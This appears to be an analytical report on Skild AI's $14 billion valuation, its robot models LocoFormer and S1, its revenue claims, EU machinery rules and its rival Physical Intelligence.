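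Circular financing is more dangerous when a supplier provides most of the money its customer spends, because the customer's demand may vanish when the supplier stops paying. That would be a concern here if Nvidia had provided a large part of the round, but there is no sign that it did. Nvidia's work with Foxconn creates a smaller loop, because any payment to Skild for the factory robots would count as Skild's revenue, which would support a higher valuation and make Nvidia's stake in Skild look more valuable. The companies have not published what Skild earns from this work.

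### Does the price still reflect expected profit?

These ties give a skeptic grounds to dismiss the $14 billion valuation. Buyers who gain only from their shares would pay roughly what they expect the shares to be worth. SoftBank could also gain through ABB, Nvidia through chip sales, and LG through better robots, while earlier investors gain a higher book value for the shares they already own. Any of them might therefore have paid more than the new shares alone were worth.

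Other buyers had no obvious reason of this kind. Macquarie Capital, part of an Australian financial group, and 1789 Capital, an American venture firm, have no known earlier stake in Skild or business with it. Pathak named both to Bloomberg alongside SoftBank, Nvidia and Bezos, which suggests their investments were not trivial. Skild's post lists seven more financial firms that also appear to be new investors: Disruptive, TF Capital, Andra Capital, Palo Alto Growth Capital, Alpha Square, Mirae Asset and Destiny. As far as is known, these firms make money only if the shares rise.

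The newcomers may not have paid the same price as everyone else, though. One buyer may have received all the discounted shares in Forge's records, one for every two it bought at full price. That buyer would have spent about $695 million, half of the round. SoftBank is the listed investor most likely to have invested that much. If it was the buyer, it paid an average of only $50.80 a share, and the newcomers paid more per share than the investor with the most to gain from the technology, which would be good evidence against the skeptic. If the discount went to newcomers instead, their participation would be much weaker evidence.

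The newcomers may not have made their own estimate of Skild's worth either, because the lead investor usually negotiates the price and the others decide whether to accept it. Their acceptance shows that they didn't find $14 billion too high, but their repayment rights also gave them some protection. A financial investor can also make money without Skild ever earning a profit, if someone later buys the shares for more.

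Skild's partners may know its technology best, but their investment is still limited evidence that the price was right. Nvidia's engineers work with Skild's and can watch its robots on a production line, which outside investors usually can't. But the 98.9% result came from S1, which Skild launched in August 2026, seven months after the round. The earlier model's trial at the same factory may have taken place before January, but no public account gives its date. A successful trial also shows only that the robot can do the job, not how much other factories will pay for it or whether a rival could do it more cheaply. Nvidia also has less need than most investors to pick the right robot company, because it can sell chips to all of them.

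The skeptic's case also has a weakness, because the business ties explain why these companies were interested in Skild better than they explain the price. A business benefit is a reason to overpay for shares only if the buyer can't get the benefit without them. ABB was already a Skild partner and could license Skild's software whether or not SoftBank bought more shares. Skild would probably use Nvidia's chips even if Nvidia owned none of the company. Shares might bring early access to new models or influence over Skild's plans, but Skild has announced no such privileges.

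The objection is stronger when applied to existing shareholders, because their paper gains depend directly on the new price. New investors last helped lead a round in July 2024, when Coatue, SoftBank and Bezos invested at a $1.5 billion valuation. SoftBank, by then a shareholder, led both rounds that raised the valuation to $14 billion.

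## How does Skild's model work, and what has it shown?

"Skild Brain" is a product name, and the models behind it have changed over time. In July 2025, Skild AI described a system of two networks. A low-rate network determines where the robot should go or what its hand should do next, and a much faster one turns this into joint angles and motor torques. Skild has since published test results for two models, LocoFormer (September 2025), for walking and rolling, and S1 (August 2026), for handling objects. Both use in-context learning, which means they adapt to something new from recent experience or an example given as input, without changing their weights.

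### Four sources of data

When it announced the Series C, Skild AI listed four sources of training data. Simulation and internet videos of people provide the data for pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. Teleoperation and robots already working for customers provide the data for post-training, which prepares the model for a particular job. Gupta told Tutova that video isn't enough because nobody becomes Roger Federer by watching him play. A player also has to practise, so Skild trains its models in simulation, under the equivalent of a strong wind or a wet ball.

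Skild AI's *Introducing S1* rates the main data sources by how closely they resemble what the robot will experience, how many tasks and scenes they cover, and how easily a company can collect more data.

| Source | Closeness to the robot | Diversity | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Gloves and hand-held devices that record a person's movements | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
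| Video from a camera worn by a person | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

The low rating for simulation's diversity is surprising, since Pathak called simulation very diverse in an interview with Wessling that same month (*Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, 2026). Both descriptions can be right, because a simulator can vary friction, weight and lighting endlessly, but an engineer usually has to build each new kind of task.

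This table omits deployed robots. In principle they are the best source of data, because they do real work and customers pay for their time. But the data cover only the jobs customers buy, and are scarce until a company has many customers. According to NVIDIA, experience from Skild's deployments also feeds into the general model only where customer agreements permit. This weakens Skild's argument that the first company to deploy will pull ahead, though it's unclear how many customers refuse.

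Skild spends three dollars checking data for every dollar it spends collecting them, because poor recordings can make a model worse.

### The missing data and the missing sense of touch

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg measures the shortage of robot data in years. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of robot recordings at the time held about one year of data, and a fleet of robots and operators had taken just under a year to make it. At that pace, collecting as much robot data as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years.

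This illustrates the current pace, which can change. If the amount recorded doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. Goldberg accepts that learned models will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and doubts only that they will do so soon enough to satisfy investors.

He is also skeptical of the substitutes. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly but is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. Goldberg would rather combine learning with conventional engineering, put robots to work on narrow jobs and collect data as they work. Robots from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages.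 He has a stake in that approach, but the figure suggests that working robots can collect data much faster than laboratories.

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and whose current company sells wheeled robots to warehouses, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes an experiment in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With numb fingertips, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record what they sense. Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture and store them, and that nobody has an equivalent for touch.

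The match experiment also shows that a person can do the task without feeling in the fingertips, though slowly and badly, while still feeling forces in the muscles and the rest of the hand. Brooks agrees that learning from demonstrations works for jobs such as folding towels, where an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. His argument is mainly about humanoids meant to match human hands, and it is weaker against a factory robot with simple grippers.

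Two days before it announced the Series C, Skild AI acknowledged in *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) that videos lack forces, torques and touch. It argued that people learn to make tea without a list of forces, by watching someone, grasping the intention and relying on what they already know about moving their own bodies. Skild wanted its model to learn the same way, using general experience from other sources and less than an hour of robot data for each new skill.

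This answer depends on the model having experience of contact, and the cheapest source is simulation, where Goldberg considers contact least accurate. Skild and Nvidia are working on better contact simulation, which suggests that they see the problem too. Pathak, Skild's chief executive, also co-wrote *FACTR 2* (2026), a paper on robot arms whose title states that learning to sense external forces improves their performance. So he seems to agree with Brooks that force matters, while betting that a model can learn a great deal before it has good force data.

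Pathak told Wessling that Skild had "millions of hours" of data. Two million hours would be about 230 years, which would cut Goldberg's gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 440. But this comparison is too favorable to Skild, because Goldberg counts only recordings that pair video with a robot's motor commands, and Skild hasn't published how many of its hours include both.

### LocoFormer: one controller for many bodies

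Engineers normally train a walking controller for one robot. They measure its limbs, weight and motors, build a simulated copy and train a network on it. The finished network uses only the last few hundred milliseconds of movement, which is enough to correct a stumble. The network usually fails if a motor burns out or a leg breaks.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, changed both the training and the memory:

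1. A program generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. It varied their joints, proportions, mass and motor behaviour at random, and copied no robot on the market.
2. The network practised on all of them by trial and error. It earned a reward when the robot moved at the commanded speed and direction, and lost some for jerky movement or high torque. Its input did not include a description of the body.
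3. The network received a long history of its own movements. It divides this history into segments of 128 time steps, and each layer of the network can draw on one segment further back. With six layers, information can come from as many as 896 steps ago, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.
4. After a fall, the robot started again and the network kept its memory of the failed attempt. The reward was added up over all attempts, so it paid to use an early fall to do better later.

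If a rolling robot's wheels lock, the network keeps sending commands to them, but the sensor readings no longer change as they would if the robot were rolling. The readings look more like those from robots that had to step to earn a reward in training, so the network's output shifts from rolling to stepping, although its weights stay the same. When the wheels unlock, the output shifts back to rolling.

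Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulated copies of ten real robots that were not in its training. Each robot tried to reach random goals in 1,000 versions of rough terrain. A score of 1 means the robot covered the whole distance.

| Controller | Average of ten robots | TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
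| Similar network given the body's measurements, but a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Older type of network with the same training as LocoFormer | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Separate specialist trained for each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network in the third row had an exact description of each robot's body but still did worse than LocoFormer, which had to infer the body from how it moved. A long memory therefore seems to help more than precise measurements, at least on unusual robots such as TRON1. LocoFormer also scored within a few points of specialist models trained on the test robot.

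The team then ran the model on four real robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree and damaged or altered them. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before swinging its thighs widely enough to move. It also coped with stilts and extra weight. In the hardest case, they stood a four-legged robot upright on its hind legs, which have no ankles. It fell twice and walked on the third attempt. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) adds that a robot run by a specialist controller flipped over when it lost its lower legs.

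Liu and colleagues give no success rates for these demonstrations. According to the project page for *LocoFormer* (2025), the model sometimes fails to adapt in time to a sudden change and has to fall and try again. Still, the paper was a finalist for the best-paper award at the Conference on Robot Learning, so researchers outside Skild have examined it, unlike most of what the company has published.

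The evidence is narrower than Skild's slogan of any robot and any task. The ten test robots were new to the model but belonged to the same broad families as the simulated ones. None was an arm, and none had to pick anything up. Training LocoFormer also took 500 times as much computing as training a specialist, so it saves computing only if it replaces more than 500 specialists. It also saves the work of measuring and tuning each machine, which may matter more. Walking is also the kind of task that already works well in simulation. Liu and colleagues expected the same method to work for other skills, but in September 2025 they had no results to support this.

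### S1: a video in, movements out

S1 applies in-context learning to handling objects. A person records a video of a task and gives it to the model as a prompt, much as a user gives written instructions to a chatbot. Without further training, the model combines the video with images from the robot's cameras and produces movements for the robot.

Skild published the timeline of one test. A plant, a pot, soil and a watering can arrived at its office at 8:54 p.m. By 9:16 the staff had moved the furniture and set up the scene. At 9:22 they finished recording one person potting the plant, and at 9:27 the robot began the same task. A conventional model would first have needed hours of teleoperation and further training.

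Skild trained S1 to do this with examples in which a demonstration was the only indication of the task, and the model had to predict the right movements for the robot. The demonstration often showed a different room, camera angle or body, so copying the positions in it would have failed. To predict well, the model had to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and how far along the task was. After training on enough different tasks, it could also do this for tasks outside the training data.

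Skild's videos show S1 potting the plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit of parts. These tasks last up to ten minutes, and the company says it trained S1 on none of them. Pathak told Wessling that after the robot flipped a pancake, the team searched its data for any example of flipping and found none. In other videos, S1 waters a plant from a cup because there is no watering can, and tops up a nearly full glass instead of pouring in the amount shown in the demonstration. These videos suggest that S1 follows the purpose of a demonstration rather than just replaying it, although Skild chose which videos to publish.

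Rivals have made similar claims. *RoboTTT* (2026), published a month earlier, reports imitation from a single human video. Skild argues that its competitors' tasks were short or already present in the training data.

### The comparison with language prompts

To measure the effect of video prompts, Skild trained one kind of model to take a video as its prompt and another to take a written instruction, as most vision-language-action models do. Both used the same data, computing and network design, except for the part of the network that reads the prompt. Skild repeated the training with different amounts of data, from 1,000 to 100,000 hours.

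On seen tasks, which appear in the training data, language was better at first, reaching 53% with 1,000 hours of data, compared with 43% for video. A short instruction is enough to identify a familiar task, while a video contains so much detail that a model with little training can focus on the wrong parts. Video overtook language as the data grew. On unseen tasks, video reached 66% with 100,000 hours, compared with 9% for language.

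This is good evidence that the prompt matters, because so much else was equal, but weaker evidence that S1 beats other companies' models. Skild built and trained the language model itself, tested it on its own tasks, and did not include a rival's model. The written account also omits the number of trials and how detailed the instructions were. An instruction like "make coffee" leaves out the steps that a ten-minute video shows, so a language model that received a new instruction at each step might do considerably better than 9%.

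Skild then post-trained the language model on up to 2,000 teleoperated examples, or episodes, of the new tasks to see how much ordinary training it would need to catch up. The model needed about 380 episodes to match the 66% that S1 achieved from a single video. Nvidia estimates that a person would need 50 to 100 hours to record that many.

With 2,000 episodes, however, the language model reached 86%. At Nvidia's rate, these would take roughly 260 to 530 hours to record, a serious expense for a task that changes every week but a small one for a factory that will run the same task for years. Skild's own post cites *FACTR 2*, which found that, given enough data on one task, a policy trained from scratch can match the best performance of a post-trained foundation model. S1's commercial advantage is therefore greatest where tasks change often or a customer has too few robots to justify the recording.

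Another test measured what happens when the scene changes. Skild took one familiar task and moved it away from the training conditions in five levels:

- Level 1: the same objects in the same places
- Level 2: objects shifted by 15 cm and turned by 30 degrees
- Level 3: objects shifted by 30 cm and turned by 45 degrees
- Level 4: different objects with the same use, at slightly different heights
- Level 5: objects placed so that the robot has to do half the actions with its other arm

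S1 and the language model both coped with small shifts, but at level 5 the language model's performance fell by up to three times as much as S1's. Skild also kept the training conditions fixed and varied how far the scene differed from the video prompt. S1 held up through level 4 and dropped sharply only at level 5, when the video showed the wrong arm doing the work. A user could fix that by recording another video. But the test used one task that the model already knew, so it is weak evidence of how S1 would perform in unfamiliar factories or on unfamiliar robots. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, also said it was an open question how well S1 would work in new settings and on new hardware.

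### Why 66% of steps is not 66% of tasks

Skild calculates all these percentages by averaging the success rate over the steps of a job. When the robot fails at a step, a person fixes the problem and the robot continues with the next one, so an early failure does not leave the later steps untested. The method is reasonable for comparing two models, but it does not measure how likely a robot left alone is to finish the job.

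If a task has ten independent steps, each with a 66% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is 1.6% (0.66¹⁰). At 86% per step, the best result after post-training, it is 22%. To finish the whole task 66% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at about 96% of steps. Some of Skild's tasks have dozens of steps, so the chance of completing them would be even lower at the same per-step rates.

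Retries could help a lot. Skild reports that S1 often tries again after a mistake. If the robot can attempt each step up to three times, and each attempt succeeds 66% of the time, it would complete 96% of steps and about two thirds of ten-step tasks. But the 66% may already include the robot's own retries, in which case they would not raise the rate further. Some mistakes, such as breaking an egg, also can't be retried.

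Steps are also linked in practice. An average success rate of 66% per step is compatible with any success rate from zero to 66% on whole tasks. A robot that does everything right in about two thirds of its runs and everything wrong in the rest, perhaps because it misread the video, completes about 66% of its tasks. One that always manages the same two thirds of the steps and never the others has the same average but never finishes a task. S1's true whole-task rate may be lower than the figure calculated for independent steps, because a person restored the scene after each failure. Without that help, a robot that set a cup down crookedly would make its own next step harder.

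Skild's videos show that S1 can finish some long tasks, but the company hasn't published how often it does so without help. That rate is what matters most to customers, because a robot that needs help every few minutes still needs a worker beside it.

The work at Nvidia's factory looks much closer to what a customer would accept. If Gupta's figure of 98.9% accuracy there refers to single steps, the model would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks, and more if the figure refers to whole tasks. Reaching that accuracy took three hours of data from the factory, so the result is evidence that the model can be post-trained quickly, not that it can learn from one video. It is unclear how widely customers use S1. Skild wrote in August 2026 that the model was already in use with commercial partners, while Gupta told Crow in September that it should be ready to install in 2027, after tests with customers.

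Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) says that models such as S1 can't become better than humans at a task because they learn from people. To overcome this limit, Skild proposes letting a model compete against earlier versions of itself in simulation. It trained a model this way on soccer for 140 simulated years and then moved it to a real humanoid, which dribbled and tackled. Skild writes that scoring was the model's only objective, but Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) points out that drills based on human movements came before the self-play. The result extends LocoFormer's success at moving a whole body but does not yet address the harder problem of precise contact with objects.

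### What investors could see in January 2026

Investors valued Skild at $14 billion before S1 existed in anything like its present form. Reuters had seen a term sheet for the round in December 2025. Skild wrote in August 2026 that it had first seen "signs of life" on short tasks about six months earlier, around February 2026.

By then, Skild had published several videos. The first, in July 2025, showed results from 2024. *Skild's Brain Helps Injured Robots Learn To Limp* reports that in the next, a humanoid climbed stairs of many sizes outside the laboratory and kept its balance while someone pulled it back with a rope. The founders also said that a robot had broken its ankle during a demonstration for important visitors and limped to the finish. LocoFormer followed in September, with numbers and a method that outsiders could examine. Paying customers were also using robots in security, construction,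 delivery, data centres, warehouses and factory assembly.

The public evidence was therefore strong for walking but weak for handling objects, which most of the jobs Skild hopes to automate require. Videos showed robots picking up dishes but included no success rates. In January, Skild still fine-tuned its model for each new skill, using up to an hour of robot data. The investors may have seen better results in private, but according to Skild's own dates, these can't have included S1's unseen ten-minute tasks.

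S1 came seven months after the January round, so it can't explain the price, but it does help in judging whether the investment was sensible. An investor who read *LocoFormer* closely could have paid for the chance that in-context learning would carry over from locomotion to manipulation. Skild showed with S1 that it does, though the success rate was still too low for most unattended work.

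## What does Skild earn, and from whom?

Skild AI has disclosed its revenue twice. In January 2026, it wrote in its Series C announcement that its "live revenue" had grown from zero to about $30 million within a few months of 2025. In September, it announced a run-rate of $100 million and more than 60 paying customers. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that these customers were using hundreds of robots and that Skild had only eight customers earlier in the year. Skild is a private company and has not published accounts, so all of these figures depend on its own statements.

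### Did Skild earn $30 million in 2025?

A run-rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It is a fair way to describe a fast-growing business, but one-off sales can distort it. If a company calculates its run-rate from December alone, a single $100,000 robot sale that month adds $1.2 million, even if the company never sells another robot.

Software investors therefore prefer annual recurring revenue, or ARR, which counts only payments that should continue, such as subscriptions. Skild described its $100 million as ARR in a heading and as "annual revenue run rate" in the text. The two are equal only if a company has no one-off sales.

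"Live revenue" has no standard meaning. Press reports treat the $30 million as money earned in 2025. The Next Web attributes the figure to Gupta, Skild's president, and Tutova writes that Skild earned it in less than six months. But Tutova's article links the figure to Skild's January post, so both reports may be based on the same ambiguous sentence in that post.

The dates make it hard to believe that Skild earned $30 million in 2025. Skild says it reached the $100 million run-rate ten months after its first commercial deployment, which puts that deployment in about November 2025. To earn $30 million in the seven weeks left of the year, it would have needed an annual rate of more than $200 million, twice the run-rate it announced in September 2026. Even if revenue had started earlier and risen steadily from zero over six months, a total of $30 million would mean $10 million a month by December,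 a run-rate of $120 million, which is still above the one it announced.

The conflict disappears if the $30 million was also a run-rate, perhaps the yearly value of contracts for robots already at work. Skild would then have been earning $2.5 million a month at the end of 2025 and $8.3 million a month in September 2026. Its actual revenue for 2025 would have been about $2 million if sales began in November, or $7.5 million if they built up over six months.

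Alternatively, customers may have paid for pilots, development work or equipment before any deployment that Skild counts as commercial. Those payments could total $30 million without continuing into 2026. But if Skild had about eight customers at the time, each would have paid nearly $4 million on average before having a working deployment. Large manufacturers do sometimes spend that much on development, but the run-rate explanation seems more likely.

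### The revenue multiples

| Revenue measure | Amount | $14 billion divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| "Live revenue", January 2026 | $30 million | 467 |
| Estimated revenue for 2026, with no growth after September | $75 million | 187 |
| Run-rate, September 2026 | $100 million | 140 |

The middle row shows what Skild would earn if its run-rate climbed evenly from $30 million at New Year to $100 million on 10 September. It would have earned about $45 million by that date, and would earn about $30 million more by the end of December.

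The multiple of 140 is a little too low, because it divides a January price by revenue that investors could only hope for at the time. At Forge's November estimate of $16.9 billion, it would be about 169. The multiple of 467 is also too low if the $30 million was a run-rate, because in that case $14 billion was between 1,900 and 7,000 times what Skild earned in 2025. Multiples this high are little help in judging whether the price was fair, because any company that has only just started selling has one. But they do show that the January investors can't have based the price on existing sales.

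### Who the customers are

Skild describes its customers mostly by trade: they move goods, make deliveries, inspect sites, provide security and prepare food. Its September announcement names three projects, all in factories or kitchens:

- With Nvidia and Foxconn, Skild is deploying two-armed robots that assemble computer systems.
- At Sumitomo Wiring Systems, it is "working towards deploying" S1 to make wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect a car's electrical parts.
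- With the Japanese trading company Mitsui, whose supply chains serve 1.4 million meals a day, it is piloting robots in commercial kitchens.

Only the Nvidia project has reached deployment. Gupta also told Crow that Skild's software is in use at Tokyo cafes and Pittsburgh International Airport, and Tutova mentions a trial at LaGuardia Airport in New York. These all look like small jobs, so most of the $100 million probably comes from customers who have not been publicly named. Nvidia calls the 60 "deployment partnerships", which is a looser term than Skild's "paying customers" and could include unpaid trials.

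In a partial breakdown of its revenue, Skild attributes 10% of the run-rate, or $10 million, to "Mobility" and 4%, or $4 million, to "Fetch solutions". The small share for mobility is surprising, because several of the trades Skild lists, such as security, inspection and delivery, mainly require a robot to get around, and its best public evidence was for walking. Unless Skild defines mobility narrowly, most of the other $86 million must come from handling objects or from work it hasn't described.

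Skild bought Fetch, a warehouse robot business, from Zebra in April 2026. *Skild acquires Fetch Robotics assets from Zebra* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that Zebra paid $291 million for Fetch in 2021 and announced in December 2025 that it was winding the business down. Pathak told Oitzman that Skild mainly wanted the team, which has years of experience deploying robots. Skild also plans to support the Fetch robots already in warehouses and sell new ones.

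The 4% figure shows that Skild's revenue growth did not come from acquiring Fetch. Many of its customers may have, though, because Skild bought Fetch in the same year that its customer count rose from eight to more than 60. Skild has not published how many came with the business. If 40 of the 60 did, those customers would pay an average of $100,000 a year and the other 20 an average of $4.8 million. Skild would then depend on a few large accounts, and losing two or three of them would cut its revenue noticeably.

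Robot makers are a different kind of customer because they can build Skild's software into their machines. Skild's partners of this kind are ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots, which makes wheeled transport robots. Oitzman sees these partnerships as a way to grow quickly, because the manufacturers already have factories, sales staff and robots in use. A licence sold this way would cost Skild little to supply. But Skild has not disclosed how many of their robots run its software, or whether it receives a fee for each machine.

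The length, prices and cancellation terms of Skild's contracts are not public. A $100 million run-rate from three-year contracts would be much safer than the same run-rate from six-month pilots.

### Software, robots or engineering?

Dividing $100 million by 60 customers gives an average of about $1.7 million per customer. Revenue per robot is less certain, because "hundreds" could mean anything from about 300 to 900.

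| Robots in use | Robots per customer | Yearly revenue per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | $333,000 |
| 600 | 10 | $167,000 |
| 900 | 15 | $111,000 |

These are high prices for software alone. Suppose a worker costs an employer $60,000 a year. A robot that works at human speed for two shifts, five days a week, saves $120,000 a year. Even at $111,000 for the software, only $9,000 is left to pay for the robot itself. A robot that never stopped would do the work of about four people and save $250,000, still less than the $333,000 in the top row. Some jobs are worth more than this because they are dangerous or hard to fill, but there are probably not enough of them to explain the average.

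Customers are therefore probably paying for more than a licence. Skild wrote in its January post that "our robots" were working in six industries, and in 2024 it was already developing its own machines for security and handling objects. If it supplies the whole robot, part of the $111,000 to $333,000 goes on motors, grippers and maintenance. If it sells the machines outright and counts the sales in its run-rate, that part of the run-rate won't automatically recur.

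Engineering work probably accounts for another part. Skild warned in a September post that a robotics company has to work out who will install a robot, connect it to the customer's other equipment, repair it and update it when the process changes. Skild also reports that its model took a week to cook its first egg and two more months to do so reliably with different eggs and in different kitchens. In its experience, the last 5% of performance takes much more effort than the first 95%. Making robots fast enough adds to the work, since one slow robot holds up a whole production line. Customers have only five to 15 robots each on average, so Skild can't spread this effort over many machines.

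Large companies may also be paying Skild to develop something they hope to use widely later. A manufacturer might spend $2 million on five robots that save it only $500,000 a year, if success would let it install 500 more at a much lower price. This would explain the high revenue per robot, and it would be good for Skild if the trials succeed. But it would mean that we can't forecast revenue by multiplying today's price per robot by a future number of robots.

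Skild hasn't published its gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of a sale, such as hardware and installation. That figure would help show whether Skild mainly sells software, because gross margins are usually much higher for software companies than for robot makers and engineering contractors. Skild also hasn't said whether it loses money on its deployments.

Skild has $1.4 billion in new funding, so it can afford such losses for a while, and it has a reason to accept them because working robots also produce training data. If 500 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record a million hours annually, which would add substantially to the "millions of hours" that Pathak has claimed. Much of that would be repetition. Skild concedes that thousands more recordings of a robot opening the same bottle cap add little to a system that already does it well,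 and it expects the benefit to come from combining many different jobs in one general model. If Skild is right, 60 customers in different trades would provide more useful training data than a single customer with the same total number of robots.

### How much of the revenue comes from S1?

S1 can already be in use with partners and still not be ready to install until 2027 if those partners are only testing it. Gupta told Crow that Skild had "definitely" tested S1 on customers and named the Nvidia factory as the best example. The work at Mitsui is a pilot, and Sumitomo's is still in preparation. S1 is therefore in a few customers' buildings, but general installation hasn't begun.

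S1 probably contributes little to the $100 million, because Skild released it only about two weeks before announcing that figure. Most of the revenue must come from earlier models, which Skild trained further for each job. The sales are good evidence that companies will pay for robots prepared this way, but they don't yet show that companies will pay for a robot that learns a new task from one video, the ability that could make each additional customer cheap to serve.

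### European rules on machines that change

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will apply to new machines sold in the EU from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", and The Next Web argues that a model which performs tasks absent from its training data is exactly what these rules were meant for. The strictest rule, which requires assessment by an outside body, covers a self-evolving machine-learning system only if it performs a safety function, according to a European Parliament summary. Stopping an arm when a person comes near is one such function. If Skild's model moves the arm and a conventional safety system stops it, the manufacturer can probably avoid this assessment.

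Other rules may cause Skild more trouble. The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep it within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Suppose a cafe buys a robot to pour coffee and later uses a video to teach it to slice bread. If the manufacturer didn't plan for knives, and the robot now needs new guards connected to its safety controls, the cafe may have made a "substantial modification" and taken on the manufacturer's legal duties. The manufacturer could prevent this by defining the task broadly, but it would then have to assess the risks of everything the definition covers.

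It is unclear whether these rules cover S1, because its weights stay fixed when it learns from a video and the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing company that stands to gain business from strict rules, favours a reading that includes models whose training ended before the sale. The official guide could settle this, but its editors had not agreed on the part about AI safety functions by November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

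Skild should be able to afford the paperwork. In July 2026 the EU decided to move the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, so that manufacturers won't need two separate assessments (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that this saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Even several times that amount would be minor for Skild. Delay would be a bigger problem, because S1's main attraction is that a new task takes minutes, and a new risk assessment for each task could take weeks. Skild hasn't disclosed whether it sells in the EU, but ABB, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots do, and as manufacturers they would have to show that a machine running Skild's software is safe.

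## What do other robot-model developers fetch, and what have their models shown?

Skild AI's closest rival is Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that also aims to build one model that can control any robot and do any task. It reached a valuation of about $11.5 billion in 2026 with no revenue, and by October it was in talks at about $20 billion. Generalist AI, a smaller developer, announced a result similar to S1's one day after Skild announced its own. Investors had valued Generalist at $2 billion that June, a seventh of Skild's valuation.

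### Physical Intelligence's rounds

Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded Physical Intelligence in 2024. It has since raised about $2.1 billion, almost as much as Skild.

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | March 2024 | $70 million | – |
| Series A | November 2024 | $400 million | $2.4 billion |
| Series B | November 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion |
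| Series C | May 2026 | $1.05 billion | $11 or $11.5 billion |
| Talks | October 2026 | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion |

The amounts come from *Physical Intelligence*, a page on the financial data site DefiLlama. It gives the Series A valuation as $2 billion, while Sacra's *Physical Intelligence* gives $2.4 billion, including the new investment. The $400 million difference equals the size of the round, so DefiLlama's figure probably excludes it. The Series B figure is from Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025), which names CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, as the lead investor. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) reported that the company was negotiating a round at a valuation of more than $11 billion, including the new investment.

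An existing share in Physical Intelligence, like one in Skild, gained less than these valuations suggest. Excluding the new money, its value roughly doubled in the Series B and grew about 1.9 times in the Series C. Overall, it grew 3.9 times in 18 months, compared with about 7.5 times for a Skild share in the 18 months before Skild's $14 billion round. But Physical Intelligence started higher, with a first reported valuation $900 million above Skild's.

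Physical Intelligence's latest funding talks, at a $20 billion valuation, came to light on 27 October. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays a Bloomberg report that two existing investors, Avenir and Lux Capital, might lead the round. Bloomberg's sources put the previous valuation at $11.5 billion and said the company did not yet have revenue. The deal does not seem to have closed, as DefiLlama still listed the May round as the latest on 22 November.

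If Physical Intelligence completed a round at $20 billion, it would be valued 43% above Skild's January price and 18% above the $16.9 billion that Forge estimated for Skild in November. Skild's supporters could argue that $14 billion was cheap, since Skild has a $100 million run-rate and Physical Intelligence has no sales. But the comparison only shows that investors price the two companies similarly, and they may be overpaying for both. Avenir and Lux would also raise the value of shares they already own, as SoftBank did at Skild.

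A company with no sales can be worth $11.5 billion only because of what its research might lead to. Skild's revenue was also small in January, so its investors were probably paying mostly for the same thing.

### How π0.7 works

Physical Intelligence calls its models π0, π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7. π0 appeared in October 2024 and π0.7 in April 2026. All are vision-language-action models, the type that Skild criticizes.

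Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network with about five billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Four billion of them come from Gemma 3, a model that Google trained on images and text and lets others download. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, produces the movements. Suppose someone asks the robot to clean the kitchen:

1. A planning model picks the next small step and puts it into words, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also give these instructions.
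2. A separate image generator draws what the robot's cameras should see once the step has succeeded. It makes a new picture for every new instruction, or after four seconds.
3. The main network receives the instruction, the generated pictures, the current camera images, up to six earlier images from each camera and the positions of the robot's joints.
4. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into the next 50 movements. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these, and the network computes new ones from the latest images.

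The pictures add detail that words leave out. For the instruction "open the fridge door," a picture of the gripper closed around the handle shows how to grip it. The refining process in the last step helps the network avoid averaging movements that would each work on their own. If a robot can reach around a cup on the left or on the right, the average of the two movements would hit the cup. Starting from random numbers lets the network settle on one side.

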